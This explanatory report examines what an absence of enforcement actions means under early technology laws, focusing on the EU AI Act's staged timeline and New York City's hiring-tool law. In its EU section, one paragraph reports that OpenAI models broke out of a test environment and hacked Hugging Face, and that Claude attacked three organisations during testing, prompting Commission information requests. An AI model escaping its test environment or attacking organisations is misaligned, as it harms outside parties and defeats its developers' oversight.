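# Interpreting an absence of enforcement actions in early technology regulation

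## What an empty enforcement record can mean

Governments regulate a new technology by requiring firms to do certain things, such as audit a hiring algorithm, report a data breach or register a chemical, and by giving a public body, the regulator, the job of making sure they comply. The regulator may be a national agency, a department of the European Commission or a city office. An enforcement action is a formal step that a regulator or court takes against a named party, such as a fine, a binding order or a prosecution. A law's enforcement record is the number of enforcement actions taken under it up to a given date. In the first years of a technology law, that number is often very low and sometimes zero.

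Some people take a record with no enforcement actions as proof that firms obey the law, and others take it as proof that nobody applies the law. Santoro's (2026) *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* describes a similar difficulty with counts of harm from AI systems. If reported harms double in a year, the systems may be failing more often, people may be reporting more, detection may have improved, or firms may have deployed twice as many systems. Nobody can tell which without knowing how many systems are in use. Enforcement records have this problem too, and they also depend on several people acting before a violation is counted.

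### From a violation to a published action

The regulated population is all the firms or systems to which a law applies, whether or not the regulator knows of them. The violation rate is the share of that population that breaks that law in a given period. A violation enters the enforcement record only if somebody notices it, the regulator investigates and decides the case, and the decision becomes public.

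Regulators learn of violations from complaints, inspections, whistle-blowers, journalists and sometimes the firms themselves. The detection rate is the share of violations that the regulator learns of, and it can be tiny. Sparrow (2010), in *Invisible harms*, gives several reasons why wrongdoing stays hidden: offenders design a fraud to escape detection, victims of blackmail fear for their reputations, and everyone involved in a bribe took part by choice. Whitley (2012), in *Five Methods for Measuring Unobserved Events*, adds offences such as tax evasion, which have no directly affected victim with a reason to call the authorities. Many technology violations are similarly hard to see. A job applicant rejected by an unlawful scoring tool, for example, usually sees only the rejection. Criminologists call unreported crimes the "dark figure", and DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA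 Content Moderation Transparency* draws a parallel with online platforms, whose published totals of blocked posts do not show how much forbidden content stayed up.

Even when a harm is public, it may be unclear whether anyone broke the law. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) examined 480 AI incidents, 219 of which fell under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. In 92.2% of those, the documents had too little detail to show whether anyone had complied. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of New York City's law on automated hiring tools, calls the extreme case "null compliance". In this situation, outsiders cannot call a missing disclosure a violation because they cannot tell whether the law applies to the firm. Researchers can then report how many firms demonstrably comply, but not how many fail to comply.

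Most cases that regulators detect go no further. In *What I'm Interested in is Something that Violates the Law*, Rossi and Parkin (2026) interviewed nine practitioners who work in or alongside EU regulators on deceptive design, meaning interfaces that trick or push users into choices that benefit the seller. Their work often begins with a sweep, sometimes of thousands of websites. Staff then screen the results, pick a few targets and gather evidence that isn't on the website, such as the actual stock behind an "only two left" message. A lawyer has to match the facts to a specific article of law, and the evidence has to hold up in court. One consumer-protection official said that regulators "cannot fine 30,000 businesses even in 100 years". Nine interviews are too few to estimate the action rate, which is the share of detected violations that lead to an enforcement action, but they do show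 where cases drop out.

An empty record may also mean that cases are still pending. Tech Policy Press' *Why Better Platform Data Won't Show Regulators What They Need to See* puts the time from the opening of a case to its published outcome at one to three years for proceedings against online platforms. Someone who searches only a central source may also miss actions that national regulators have taken. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, compiles their actions but publishes no comprehensive list, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Cost of Data Protection Compliance*.

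### Six explanations for a zero

The enforcement record will be empty if this chain breaks at any point or if there are too few violations to start it. Debates about new laws usually focus on four explanations for an empty record.

An enforcement record may be empty because there is little to punish, for two possible reasons. Firms may comply because compliance is cheap, customary or demanded by customers, and would do so without any threat of penalties. For example, a cloud provider whose corporate clients insist on a security audit will commission one whatever the statute requires. Or firms may be deterred, complying because they expect the regulator to catch and penalise them if they do not.

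In the other two, violations are common. The regulator may have a capacity limit, meaning too little staff, money, expertise or legal power to find violations or finish cases. When the European Commission gained powers over the most advanced AI models under the EU's AI Act on 2 August 2026, the unit that evaluates those models had 36 staff, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Whether 36 is too few depends on the caseload. A capacity limit may also be deliberate. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, points out that legislators who have lost enthusiasm for a law find it much easier to cut the enforcement budget than to amend the statute, and that regulated businesses may lobby for the cut.

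The last of the four explanations is that violations go undetected. The regulator might be able to act but never learns that it should. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) describes a financial precedent, a "culture of non-compliance" in the early days of the US Bank Secrecy Act, which requires banks to report suspicious transactions. The paper proposes that the regulator coach firms but also show early that it will issue more than trivial penalties for deliberate breaches.

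An often forgotten explanation is that too little time has passed. If cases take two years, a law that took effect eight months ago will have an empty record, however many firms break it and however good its regulator is. Early steps, such as questioning a company, do not count as enforcement actions. For example, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November 2026 the European Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest AI developers, about safety incidents.

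An empty record can also reflect informal resolution, which means closing a case by advice, a warning or an agreed correction. A regulator that works this way can correct hundreds of firms and still have no enforcement actions on record. Some of the officials Rossi and Parkin interviewed write to a firm first, explain how it can comply, and fine it only if it persists. After the UK's privacy regulator imposed fines of tens of millions of pounds in 2020, many lawyers expected more, but they did not come. The law firm Freshfields attributes this to a preference for outcomes over punishment. John Edwards, who became Information Commissioner in 2022, said in November of that year that enforcement is "a series of graduated responses to non-compliance".

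These explanations overlap. A short-staffed office inspects less, so its detection rate falls along with its action rate, and it may well prefer letters because it lacks the resources to litigate.

### The expected number of actions

A little arithmetic shows how weak the evidence of a bare zero is. Multiply the links of the chain together and the result is the number of published actions one should expect by a given date:

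E = population × violation rate × detection rate × action rate × share of cases finished by now

Suppose each of N firms independently has the same small chance q of ending up in a published action. The expected number of such firms, E, is Nq, and the chance of seeing no action at all is (1 − q)^N, which is about e^(−E), where e is about 2.718. That chance is about 5% when E is 3 and about 90% when E is 0.1.

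In this example, a law covers 1,000 firms and all cases have finished, so the last factor is 1. The rates below are invented, but none is outlandish.

| Situation | Violation rate | Detection rate | Action rate | Firms in violation | E | Chance of a zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High compliance | 0.1% | 30% | 50% | 1 | 0.15 | 86% |
| Hidden violations | 20% | 0.1% | 50% | 200 | 0.10 | 90% |
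| Overloaded regulator | 20% | 30% | 0.2% | 200 | 0.12 | 89% |

One firm breaks the law in the high-compliance case and 200 do in each of the other two, yet an empty record is the normal result in all three. An observer who thought the three cases equally likely should therefore barely change that view on learning that the record is empty, moving from 33% each to roughly 32%, 34% and 33%.

An empty record rules out the combination of frequent violations, good detection, a regulator that acts and enough time for cases to finish. If 20% of the firms violate, the regulator detects 30% of violations and acts on half of those, and all the cases have finished, E is 30 and the chance of an empty record is less than one in a trillion. But if only 1% of those cases have finished, E drops to 0.3 and the chance of an empty record rises to 74%.

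The formula also overstates the strength of the evidence, because regulators bring cases in campaigns, so the cases are not independent. Suppose an agency has a one-in-ten chance of running a sweep this year, takes 30 actions if it does, and takes none otherwise. E is 3, so the formula gives a 5% chance of no actions, but the true chance is 90%.

Changes in the number of enforcement actions are hardly easier to interpret than the number itself. Whitley cites a RAND study which found that the US border agency credited rising apprehensions in some sectors to better operations and falling apprehensions in others to deterrence. *Measuring Performance in a Modern Police Organization* describes a scenario in which a successful campaign against domestic violence raises reported crime and lowers the conviction rate. Harrington and Chang (2009) show in *Modeling the Birth and Death of Cartels* that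 a policy can catch more cartels and discourage new ones without changing the number of convictions.

### Deterrence and the missing threat

The table has a single row for high compliance, but firms may comply because penalties deter them or for other reasons. Both explanations produce the same violation rate, the same E and the same count of zero enforcement actions. They differ only in that deterred firms would start to violate the rules if the threat of penalties were removed.

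The usual model of deterrence comes from a 1968 article by the economist Gary Becker, reprinted as *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974). It assumes that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. A firm that cares only about average profit therefore complies when the expected penalty, which is the probability of punishment times its size, exceeds the gain from violating. In Stigler's example, a one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine makes an expected penalty of $100, which would deter an offence worth $80 but not one worth $150. Becker writes the number of offences as a function O(p, f, u), where p is the probability of conviction, f the punishment, and u everything else, including the income available from lawful work and other reasons to comply, such as "law-abidingness". Since the expected penalty is p times f, a low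 probability with a heavy fine can deter a firm that cares only about average profit as effectively as a high probability with a light one, so rare penalties do not prove that deterrence is weak.

Using the table's figures in the model and assuming a fine of €1 million, a violator in the high-compliance case faces a 15% chance of punishment (30% × 50%), or an expected penalty of €150,000. The expected penalty is €500 with hidden violations and €600 with an overloaded regulator. If breaking the rule is worth €10,000 to a typical firm, firms comply under the strong regulator and violate under the two weak ones, yet all three regulators end up with an empty record. However, firms respond to how likely they think punishment is, and in a law's early years they have little basis for judging this without past cases. A new law may deter for a while on reputation alone.

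The explanation matters because people use the same zero to argue for repeal, for a bigger budget and for leaving the law alone. Repeal does little harm if the 999 compliant firms would comply anyway. If the threat of enforcement keeps them compliant, repeal could raise the number of violators from one to 200. More money helps only if it is spent on the step that is failing. Where violations are hidden, doubling the action rate from 50% to 100% raises E from 0.1 to 0.2, whereas raising detection from 0.1% to 10% raises it to 10. Where the regulator is overloaded, raising the action rate does more, and better detection would mostly lengthen the queue. Agencies are not neutral judges of this. Stigler describes an enforcement agency's annual report as in effect a plea for a larger appropriation, and complains that such reports contain no criterion for how much enforcement is enough.

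The meaning of an empty enforcement record has been disputed under several laws. No fines were issued in the early years of the US health privacy rules, and critics and officials interpreted this in opposite ways. When critics called the GDPR toothless, the law firm Linklaters replied in *Is the GDPR not properly enforced* that the absence of major decisions "should however not be mistaken for inaction" and that it was too early to judge.

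## Checking the count and the calendar: the EU AI Act

Before explaining a count of zero enforcement actions, it helps to check that the count is correct and that it could have been higher. The check requires only legal texts, official announcements and a calendar. It covers what the count includes, where an action would appear, whether anyone had the power to act during the period, and whether a case could have finished by now.

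The EU's AI Act shows why the check should come first. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It bans some practices, such as social scoring, and regulates "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets credit. It also sets transparency rules for chatbots and deepfakes, and separate rules for general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT. On 6 December 2026, 28 months after the Act entered into force, there was no credible report of a fine under it.

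### What belongs in the count

Someone who counts only fines will miss much of what the regulator can do. The European Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office, and *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists the Commission's powers. It can demand documents and information (Article 91) and test a model or demand access to it (Article 92). It can order a company to comply, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Article 93). It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101), including for a false or incomplete answer to an information request.

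Before it issues an order, the Commission normally holds a "structured dialogue" with the company. The company can offer commitments, which the Commission can then make binding. A decision to make them binding would be an enforcement action, but a count of fines would not include it because the company paid nothing.

Information requests are not enforcement actions, but they should be counted separately because they show that the regulator is using its powers. News reports often confuse the two. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, October 2026) described the EU as "investigating" OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that a Commission spokesperson said in December that it had "only sent requests for information" to the two companies. A count based on headlines would have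 included an investigation that had not formally begun.

The Commission sent its first requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Two days later Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed the first use of the powers in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. She did not name the recipients but said they included some developers of the most advanced models. The Commission asked these developers how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright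 rules.

Virkkunen also said that the Commission had not written to every developer, because it was already in close contact with some of them. The number of requests is therefore a poor measure of how many companies the Commission is examining.

The copyright requests also provide some evidence about compliance. The Act requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train a model, and the Commission wrote to those that had not published one or had not answered its informal questions. It therefore knew of apparent gaps in compliance even though it had issued no fines under the Act. Some of these gaps may be lawful, because models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

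The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic followed incidents that both companies disclosed in the summer. OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's Claude had attacked three organisations during testing. According to Stanciuc, the Commission wrote to both companies in October. Uuk reported that it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies. Bloomberg had reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could open that month or slip to January. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that these would be the first formal cases under the Act.

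The count on 6 December 2026 therefore depends on the unit:

| What someone might count | Number under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Fines by the Commission | 0 |
| Orders or binding commitments by the Commission | None reported |
| Formal proceedings opened by the Commission | 0 |
| Companies that received a formal information request | More than 30 |
| Fines by national authorities | None credibly reported |

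The last row is the least certain because the Act has several enforcers and no single public register of penalties. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the Commission's AI Office covers general-purpose models, AI systems that a company builds on its own model, and systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities cover other AI systems, and the European Data Protection Supervisor covers those that EU institutions use. Article 99 requires member states to report their fines to the Commission once a year, and the Act's public database is for high-risk systems. A modest fine that a national authority announced only in the local language could go unnoticed for months.

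In many countries it was unclear which authority to ask. Member states had to designate their authorities and a single point of contact by 2 August 2025. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, notes that in March 2026 the Commission's list had contact points for eight of the 27. A country missing from the list may have chosen an authority without notifying the Commission, but the Commission wrote in May 2026 that designation was still under way.

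### When the power to fine began

The Act's eight original prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025, but the enforcement rules did not apply for most of the 22 months that followed, so it is misleading to count that whole period as time without a fine.

The legal texts are confusing on this point. Article 113, which ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* reproduces as amended, says that the Act generally applies from 2 August 2026 but lists parts that started earlier. One of these is Chapter XII, on penalties, which has applied since 2 August 2025 except for Article 101. The chapter includes Article 99, under which member states must set penalties of up to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. It therefore looks as if national authorities could fine a company for a prohibited practice from August 2025.

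The European Commission gave a later date in its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (May 2026), writing that the rules on enforcing the prohibitions "will only apply as from 2 August 2026".

The two dates are compatible because they apply to different chapters. Chapter XII fixes the maximum fines and obliges governments to legislate for them. Chapter IX, on market surveillance, contains the powers an authority needs to build a case, such as demanding documents, testing a system and ordering it off the market. Article 113 does not list Chapter IX among the provisions that apply early, so that chapter applies from the default date of 2 August 2026. The law firm Simmons & Simmons made this argument in *Enforcement of the EU AI Act*, contradicting widespread reports that the investigative powers would start in full in August 2025. From August 2025 to August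 2026, the Act set maximum fines but provided no EU-wide powers to investigate and establish a violation.

On 8 May 2025, Denmark adopted its own legislation to implement the Act, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies boundary between influence and manipulation under AI Act*. An authority with a national statute may have been able to act before August 2026, so a thorough count has to include national announcements from before then too.

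Obligations for new general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but Article 113 delays Article 101, which contains the Commission's power to fine. EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models* reports that the Commission planned for the AI Office to work closely with companies in the first year and help them comply. The powers have since taken effect, but according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the AI Office still describes "technical compliance dialogues" as its preferred first tool and turns to formal powers if the dialogues do not settle its concerns.

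The high-risk rules are also easy to misread because their dates moved. In its May report, the Commission still gave 2 August 2026 as the starting date for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring and credit, while noting that it might change. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the "Digital Omnibus on AI", then changed *Article 113* to postpone those rules to 2 December 2027 and the rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products to 2 August 2028. It also added a ninth prohibition, on systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material, which has applied since 2 December 2026.

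Anyone working from the original text would expect enforcement of rules that do not yet apply. Official statements can also mislead. Cornelißen reports that on 11 September a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, told journalists that "the AI Act is fully enforced", although the high-risk rules would not apply for more than a year.

The table shows how many days each set of rules had been both applicable and enforceable by 6 December 2026, leaving aside any earlier national powers.

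| Rules | Apply from | Enforceable days so far |
|---|---|---|
| Eight original prohibitions | 2 February 2025 | 126 |
| General-purpose models released since 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2025 | 126 |
| General-purpose models released before 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | 0 |
| Transparency for chatbots and deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | 126 |
| Ban on AI-generated sexual abuse images | 2 December 2026 | 4 |
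| High-risk systems, such as hiring and credit tools | 2 December 2027 | 0 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2028 | 0 |

The prohibitions had been law for 672 days, and for the first 546 of them, or 81%, the Act's enforcement rules did not apply. No fine was possible in those 546 days, so the absence of fines is not evidence of how many companies broke the rules. The same is true of every row with a zero in the last column.

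### Fines that nobody issued

The calendar also exposes false reports of enforcement. In late February 2026, Praesum.ai, an AI governance advisory company, published *First EU AI Act Fines Issued* (2026). According to the page, the Commission had issued three enforcement decisions on 14 February, fining a German insurer €7.2 million, a Dutch recruitment-software company €6.8 million and a Belgian public body €4.4 million, all for missing paperwork or human oversight on high-risk systems.

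None of this could have happened under the law as it stood. In February 2026 the high-risk rules were still almost six months from applying, even under the original timetable. The Commission had no power to fine until August, and that power covers providers of general-purpose models, not insurers or recruitment companies. National authorities will enforce most of the high-risk rules. Three months after the supposed decisions, the Commission told the European Parliament and the Council that the high-risk obligations did not yet apply, and it mentioned no fines.

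The page also has faults that a reader could spot without knowing the Act. It doesn't name the three defendants or give reference numbers for the decisions, although the cases are supposedly public. According to the page, the systems were in use "before the compliance deadlines expired", which would mean that the Commission fined organisations for missing a deadline that had not passed. The page also gives the date 14 February 2026, which was a Saturday.

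People copy false reports like this one. A compliance officer who reads about €18.4 million in fines may put the figure in a presentation, and the next person to search for AI Act fines will find two pages that repeat it instead of one. The remedy is to trace every reported fine to a named party, a named authority and an article of law, and then to check that the article applied on the date of the decision. Fines on AI companies under other laws, such as the GDPR, should also be left out of the AI Act's count.

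### Whether a case could have finished

The AI Act has no finished cases from which to estimate how long one takes, so any figure has to come from another law.

In May 2019, a year after the GDPR took effect, the UK's privacy regulator had not issued any fines under it. Both the regulator and Robert Wassall, head of legal services at the cybersecurity firm ThinkMarble, treated this as a matter of timing. Wassall told Verdict (2019) that under the previous law it had taken around 500 days to get from a breach to a fine, so he expected no GDPR fines in Britain until October 2019. The regulator said it would issue some sooner, once it had completed the legal steps.

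The 500-day figure is one lawyer's rough estimate, and it concerns a different regulator enforcing a different law. It runs from the breach, so it includes the time before the regulator knew that anything was wrong. The time from opening a case to finishing it must be somewhat shorter. Some cases also move much faster, as when France's regulator fined Google €50 million within nine months of the GDPR's start. The estimate still helps in judging whether 104 days, the time from the first information requests on 24 August to 6 December 2026, is long enough for a count of zero enforcement actions to be informative.

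If every case took exactly 500 days, a case opened on 24 August 2026 would end on 6 January 2028. None would have finished by 6 December 2026.

Real cases vary in length. A simple way to allow for this is to assume that an open case has the same chance, 1 in 500, of ending on any given day. Case lengths then follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 500 days, and the share of cases that finish within t days is

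1 − e^(−t/500)

For t = 104 this is 1 − e^(−0.208), or about 19%.

That is probably too high, because a constant daily chance implies that about 2% of cases would end in the first ten days, before a company had time to answer a letter. A proper case has several steps. Suppose there are four, such as collecting information, testing the model, holding the structured dialogue and deciding, and that the length of each follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 125 days. The average case still takes 500 days, but only about 1% finish within 104 days.

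| Assumption about case length | Share finished after 104 days |
|---|---|
| Always 500 days | 0% |
| Four steps averaging 125 days each | 1% |
| Exponential, mean of 3 years | 9% |
| Exponential, mean of 500 days | 19% |
| Exponential, mean of 400 days | 23% |
| Exponential, mean of 1 year | 25% |

The mean of 400 days includes 100 days for the regulator to learn of a breach. The means of one and three years are the ends of the range Tech Policy Press gives for proceedings against online platforms, which the Commission also runs. Under every assumption, at least three-quarters of the cases would still be open.

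These shares are the last factor in the formula for E, the expected number of published actions. They determine how many cases the Commission would have needed to open on 24 August for an empty record to be surprising. Suppose every finished case ends in a fine. If each case has a 19% chance of finishing, the probability that none of n cases has finished is 0.81^n, which falls below 5% once n reaches 15. Under the four-step assumption, reaching that threshold takes nearly 290 cases. By 6 December the Commission had opened no formal proceedings.

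Even the 104 days are generous, because an information request does not open a case. If the Commission opens proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic in mid-January 2027 that take 500 days, they will end around the end of May 2028. The Commission may also close them without a decision. The Act exempts research activities, and Stanciuc reports that legal experts doubt whether it covers incidents that happened during internal testing. A case closed this way would leave no fine in the record even though the Commission had noticed the incident, had the power to act and had spent time on it.

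Staffing could slow cases further. Stan's figure of 36 people covers only the AI Office unit that evaluates models, but anyone testing a model for one investigation is unavailable for another.

Fines for ignoring information requests could have come sooner than other fines. Euractiv explains that if a company doesn't answer a request, the Commission can send another, and can fine the company if it doesn't answer that one either. These fines don't require model testing or an argument about risk, so 104 days might have been enough. Their absence is weak evidence that most recipients replied. The Commission has confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic did.

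### What the zero can show in December 2026

The lack of enforcement actions under the AI Act supports only narrow conclusions. The Commission did not fine companies within four months of gaining the power to do so, but few people expected fines that soon. This is not evidence that companies comply, and the copyright requests suggest that some did not comply fully. It is also not evidence that the Commission will not act. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, urges the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations, withdrawals and fines, and too little time has passed to conclude that it has refused to take these steps.

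A count of zero enforcement actions will become more informative at different times for different rules, so a single count for the whole Act hides the difference. If cases over general-purpose models open early in 2027 and take about as long as the British ones did, an empty record in the second half of 2028 would need an explanation other than the time cases take. The high-risk rules apply only from December 2027, and 500 days after that is April 2029.

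California's law on advanced AI, known as SB 53, needs the same check. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state. Only the Attorney General can seek its penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, and must do so in a civil lawsuit. Its enforcement record is therefore found in the Attorney General's announcements and court dockets, rather than in a register of fines. An empty record on 6 December 2026 would cover 339 days in force. If case lengths are exponentially distributed with a mean of 500 days, even a case opened on the first day would have had only a 49% chance of finishing by then. The first official summaries of incident reports are not due until 2027.

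## Finding out who is covered and whether complaints arrive: New York's hiring law

New York City's law on automated hiring tools took effect on 5 July 2023. By 6 December 2026 it had been in force for 1,250 days, two and a half times the 500 days that one British lawyer allowed for a privacy fine, so slow cases can no longer explain a lack of penalties. The enforcement record of the first two years is almost empty. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* summarises a state audit of that period, which described enforcement actions as rare and short on detail.

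To learn anything about employers from that record, an observer needs to know how many firms the law covers and whether reports of violations can reach the regulator. Nobody knows how many firms New York's law covers, and when state auditors tested the city's complaint line, most of their calls were misdirected.

### What the law requires

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) applies to "automated employment decision tools". These are programs, such as CV rankers, that use machine learning or statistics to score, classify or recommend people, and that substantially assist or replace an employer's judgement in hiring or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results on its website. The employer must also notify candidates who live in the city at least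 ten business days before using the tool on them.

The auditor calculates the selection rate, which is the share of applicants the tool lets through, for each sex and each racial or ethnic group. Dividing a group's rate by the rate of the most successful group gives its impact ratio. In an example from the city's rules, a tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants (52%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%), so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. US employment regulators use a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, under which a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.5 complies by publishing that figure.

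The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, as is each failure to notify a candidate. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year but notes that the law doesn't specify whether violations also multiply by tool, applicant or job advert. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints.

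### Who the law covers

The department's rules define "substantially assist or replace" narrowly. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways.

Suppose two employers buy the same program for scoring CVs. One weights the score at 40% in its decisions, and an interview and work experience at 30% each. The other weights all three equally. Only the first needs a bias audit, even if the program would give each applicant the same score at both firms. Outsiders cannot see the weights, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered.

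*Null Compliance* measured what outsiders can find. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, 155 student investigators searched the websites and the LinkedIn and Indeed profiles of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers drew these employers at random from a list of 511, mostly firms that had hired recent Cornell University graduates, so professional jobs are over-represented. The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only after someone applies.

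The researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices across the whole sample. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, they found 14 reports and 12 notices. Only 11 employers in the whole sample had published both documents in a form that met the researchers' reading of the law.

The study lists seven possible reasons for a missing document, so these numbers may not reflect widespread noncompliance. The table compares each reason with the city's requirements.

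| Why a search finds nothing | Is the employer breaking the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no automated hiring tool | No |
| It uses one but has never heard of the law | Yes, if the tool is covered |
| It has decided that its tool is not covered | Only if it is wrong |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it uses the tool in the meantime |
| It has an audit but keeps it private to limit legal risk | Yes |
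| It sends notices by email or post | Not for that reason, but the audit summary must still be online |
| It has posted the documents somewhere hard to find | Possibly, because the rules require a clear and conspicuous place |

An outsider cannot tell which row applies to a particular employer, so the result is null compliance. The term describes what the public knows about an employer, which in fact either complies or does not.

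The compliance rate among the 267 employers therefore depends on a number that nobody has:

| Employers using a covered tool | Compliance rate with 14 reports | Violators |
|---|---|---|
| All 267 | 5% | 253 |
| 134 (half) | 10% | 120 |
| 67 (a quarter) | 21% | 53 |
| 14 | 100% | 0 |

Even this table counts every employer with a report as one that needed it. One employer published its audit but said in a long disclaimer that the law did not cover its tool.

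The researchers also emailed employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. If the same share held among the 267, about 31 would be covered, and nearly half of those would have published a report. But firms chose whether to reply and judged their own status, and a firm hiding a tool had little reason to reply. One firm said that because of the law it did not use such tools for New York jobs, though it used them elsewhere. It had complied by avoiding the tools, but someone searching its website could not tell it from a violator.

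Some employers do violate the law. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Employers have a motive to withhold an audit, because a published ratio below 0.8 could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination, and a lawyer may consider the city's penalties the smaller risk. The interviews do not show how common this is.

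### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit report published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44, covering 116 audits. About 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, had published one, while more than 98% used software to track applicants, according to an industry report. The gap between those figures does not measure violations, because some of that software does not score candidates, and some tools that do may fall outside the city's definition.

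The city keeps no public collection of the audit reports. Some employers and auditors posted each new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results, and one report disappeared before the researchers could verify its data. Anyone who starts looking later cannot reliably reconstruct who complied in the first year.

The reports are also incomplete. Gerchick and colleagues found missing demographic data, opaque pooling of figures, questionable use of test data, and measures that did not reflect how employers use the tools. Missing data alone can change a result. In the city's example, the auditor leaves out 250 applicants whose sex or race is unknown. If just 22 of them were Black applicants whom the tool rejected, the impact ratio for Black applicants would fall from 0.84 to just below 0.8. When the researchers allowed for missing data in the real audits, they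 found that the tools could often violate the four-fifths rule.

This makes the good results in the earlier sample hard to interpret. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that *Null Compliance* collected were below 0.8. Most tools may perform that well, or employers with worse results may have kept them private. Several auditors said in the companion study that many tools on the market fail the four-fifths rule, which supports the second explanation.

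### Whether complaints reach the department

Applicants have to suspect a violation before they can complain. They learn that a tool is in use from the notice, but an employer that ignores the law sends no notice, so the most complete violations are the hardest for applicants to detect. Even the students, who had training and knew what to look for, often found nothing after clicking through an average of 17 to 19 pages.

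An applicant who did suspect something could call 311, the city's general hotline. The State Comptroller, who audits state and local agencies in New York, had staff make test calls about hiring tools. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of these calls never reached the department. According to Timko and Schmidt, the hotline often sent callers to other agencies, and it told one caller to take the complaint to the employer accused of the violation. The city's system failed to log most of the test calls as complaints about hiring tools. The online instructions also did not explain how to file this kind of complaint.

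RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), an unofficial compliance guide, gives the number of test calls as 12, of which three arrived. With so few calls, the 95% confidence interval for the share that arrive is wide, from about 5% to 57%, but even 57% would be too low for a reliable hotline.

According to the same guide, the department received two real complaints between July 2023 and June 2025. If a quarter of complaints arrived, people made about eight, and if only 5% arrived, they made about 40. Both numbers are tiny for a city with millions of workers, so the faulty hotline cannot be the main reason the department received so few. Most affected applicants probably never complained, either because they had nothing to complain about or because they could not tell that they did.

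Cunningham and Witt (2026) note in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* that the department never checked whether 311 and its other channels were capturing complaints under the law. In June 2025, while the audit was still under way, Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga told the City Council that the department had not received a significant number of complaints and would "continue to maintain a culture of compliance" through education (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025).

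### A second reading of the same files

The department did review the published audits of 32 companies without waiting for complaints, and it found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential problems, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and the public posting of results.

If all 17 were real violations and the department's one finding was among them, the department detected 1 in 17, or about 6%. If a full investigation confirmed only five, including the department's finding, the rate would be 20%. The count is "at least 17", so the rate could also be below 6%. The 17 are problems rather than companies, so they do not show that 17 of the 32 firms broke the law.

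A reviewer looking for faults in another agency's work may also read the rules strictly. Still, the difference between one and 17 is large, and DLA Piper reports a procedural reason for it. Staff had not used the department's own "Enforcement Workbook" or consulted the city's technology office, which was available to help with technical judgements.

The 6% measures how well staff spotted problems in documents they had already opened. The detection rate for everyone the law covers is probably much lower, because the 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits, compiled at Cornell and by the American Civil Liberties Union. An employer that uses a covered tool without any audit breaks the law more plainly, but it could not have been in the sample, and it leaves no document for a reviewer to read.

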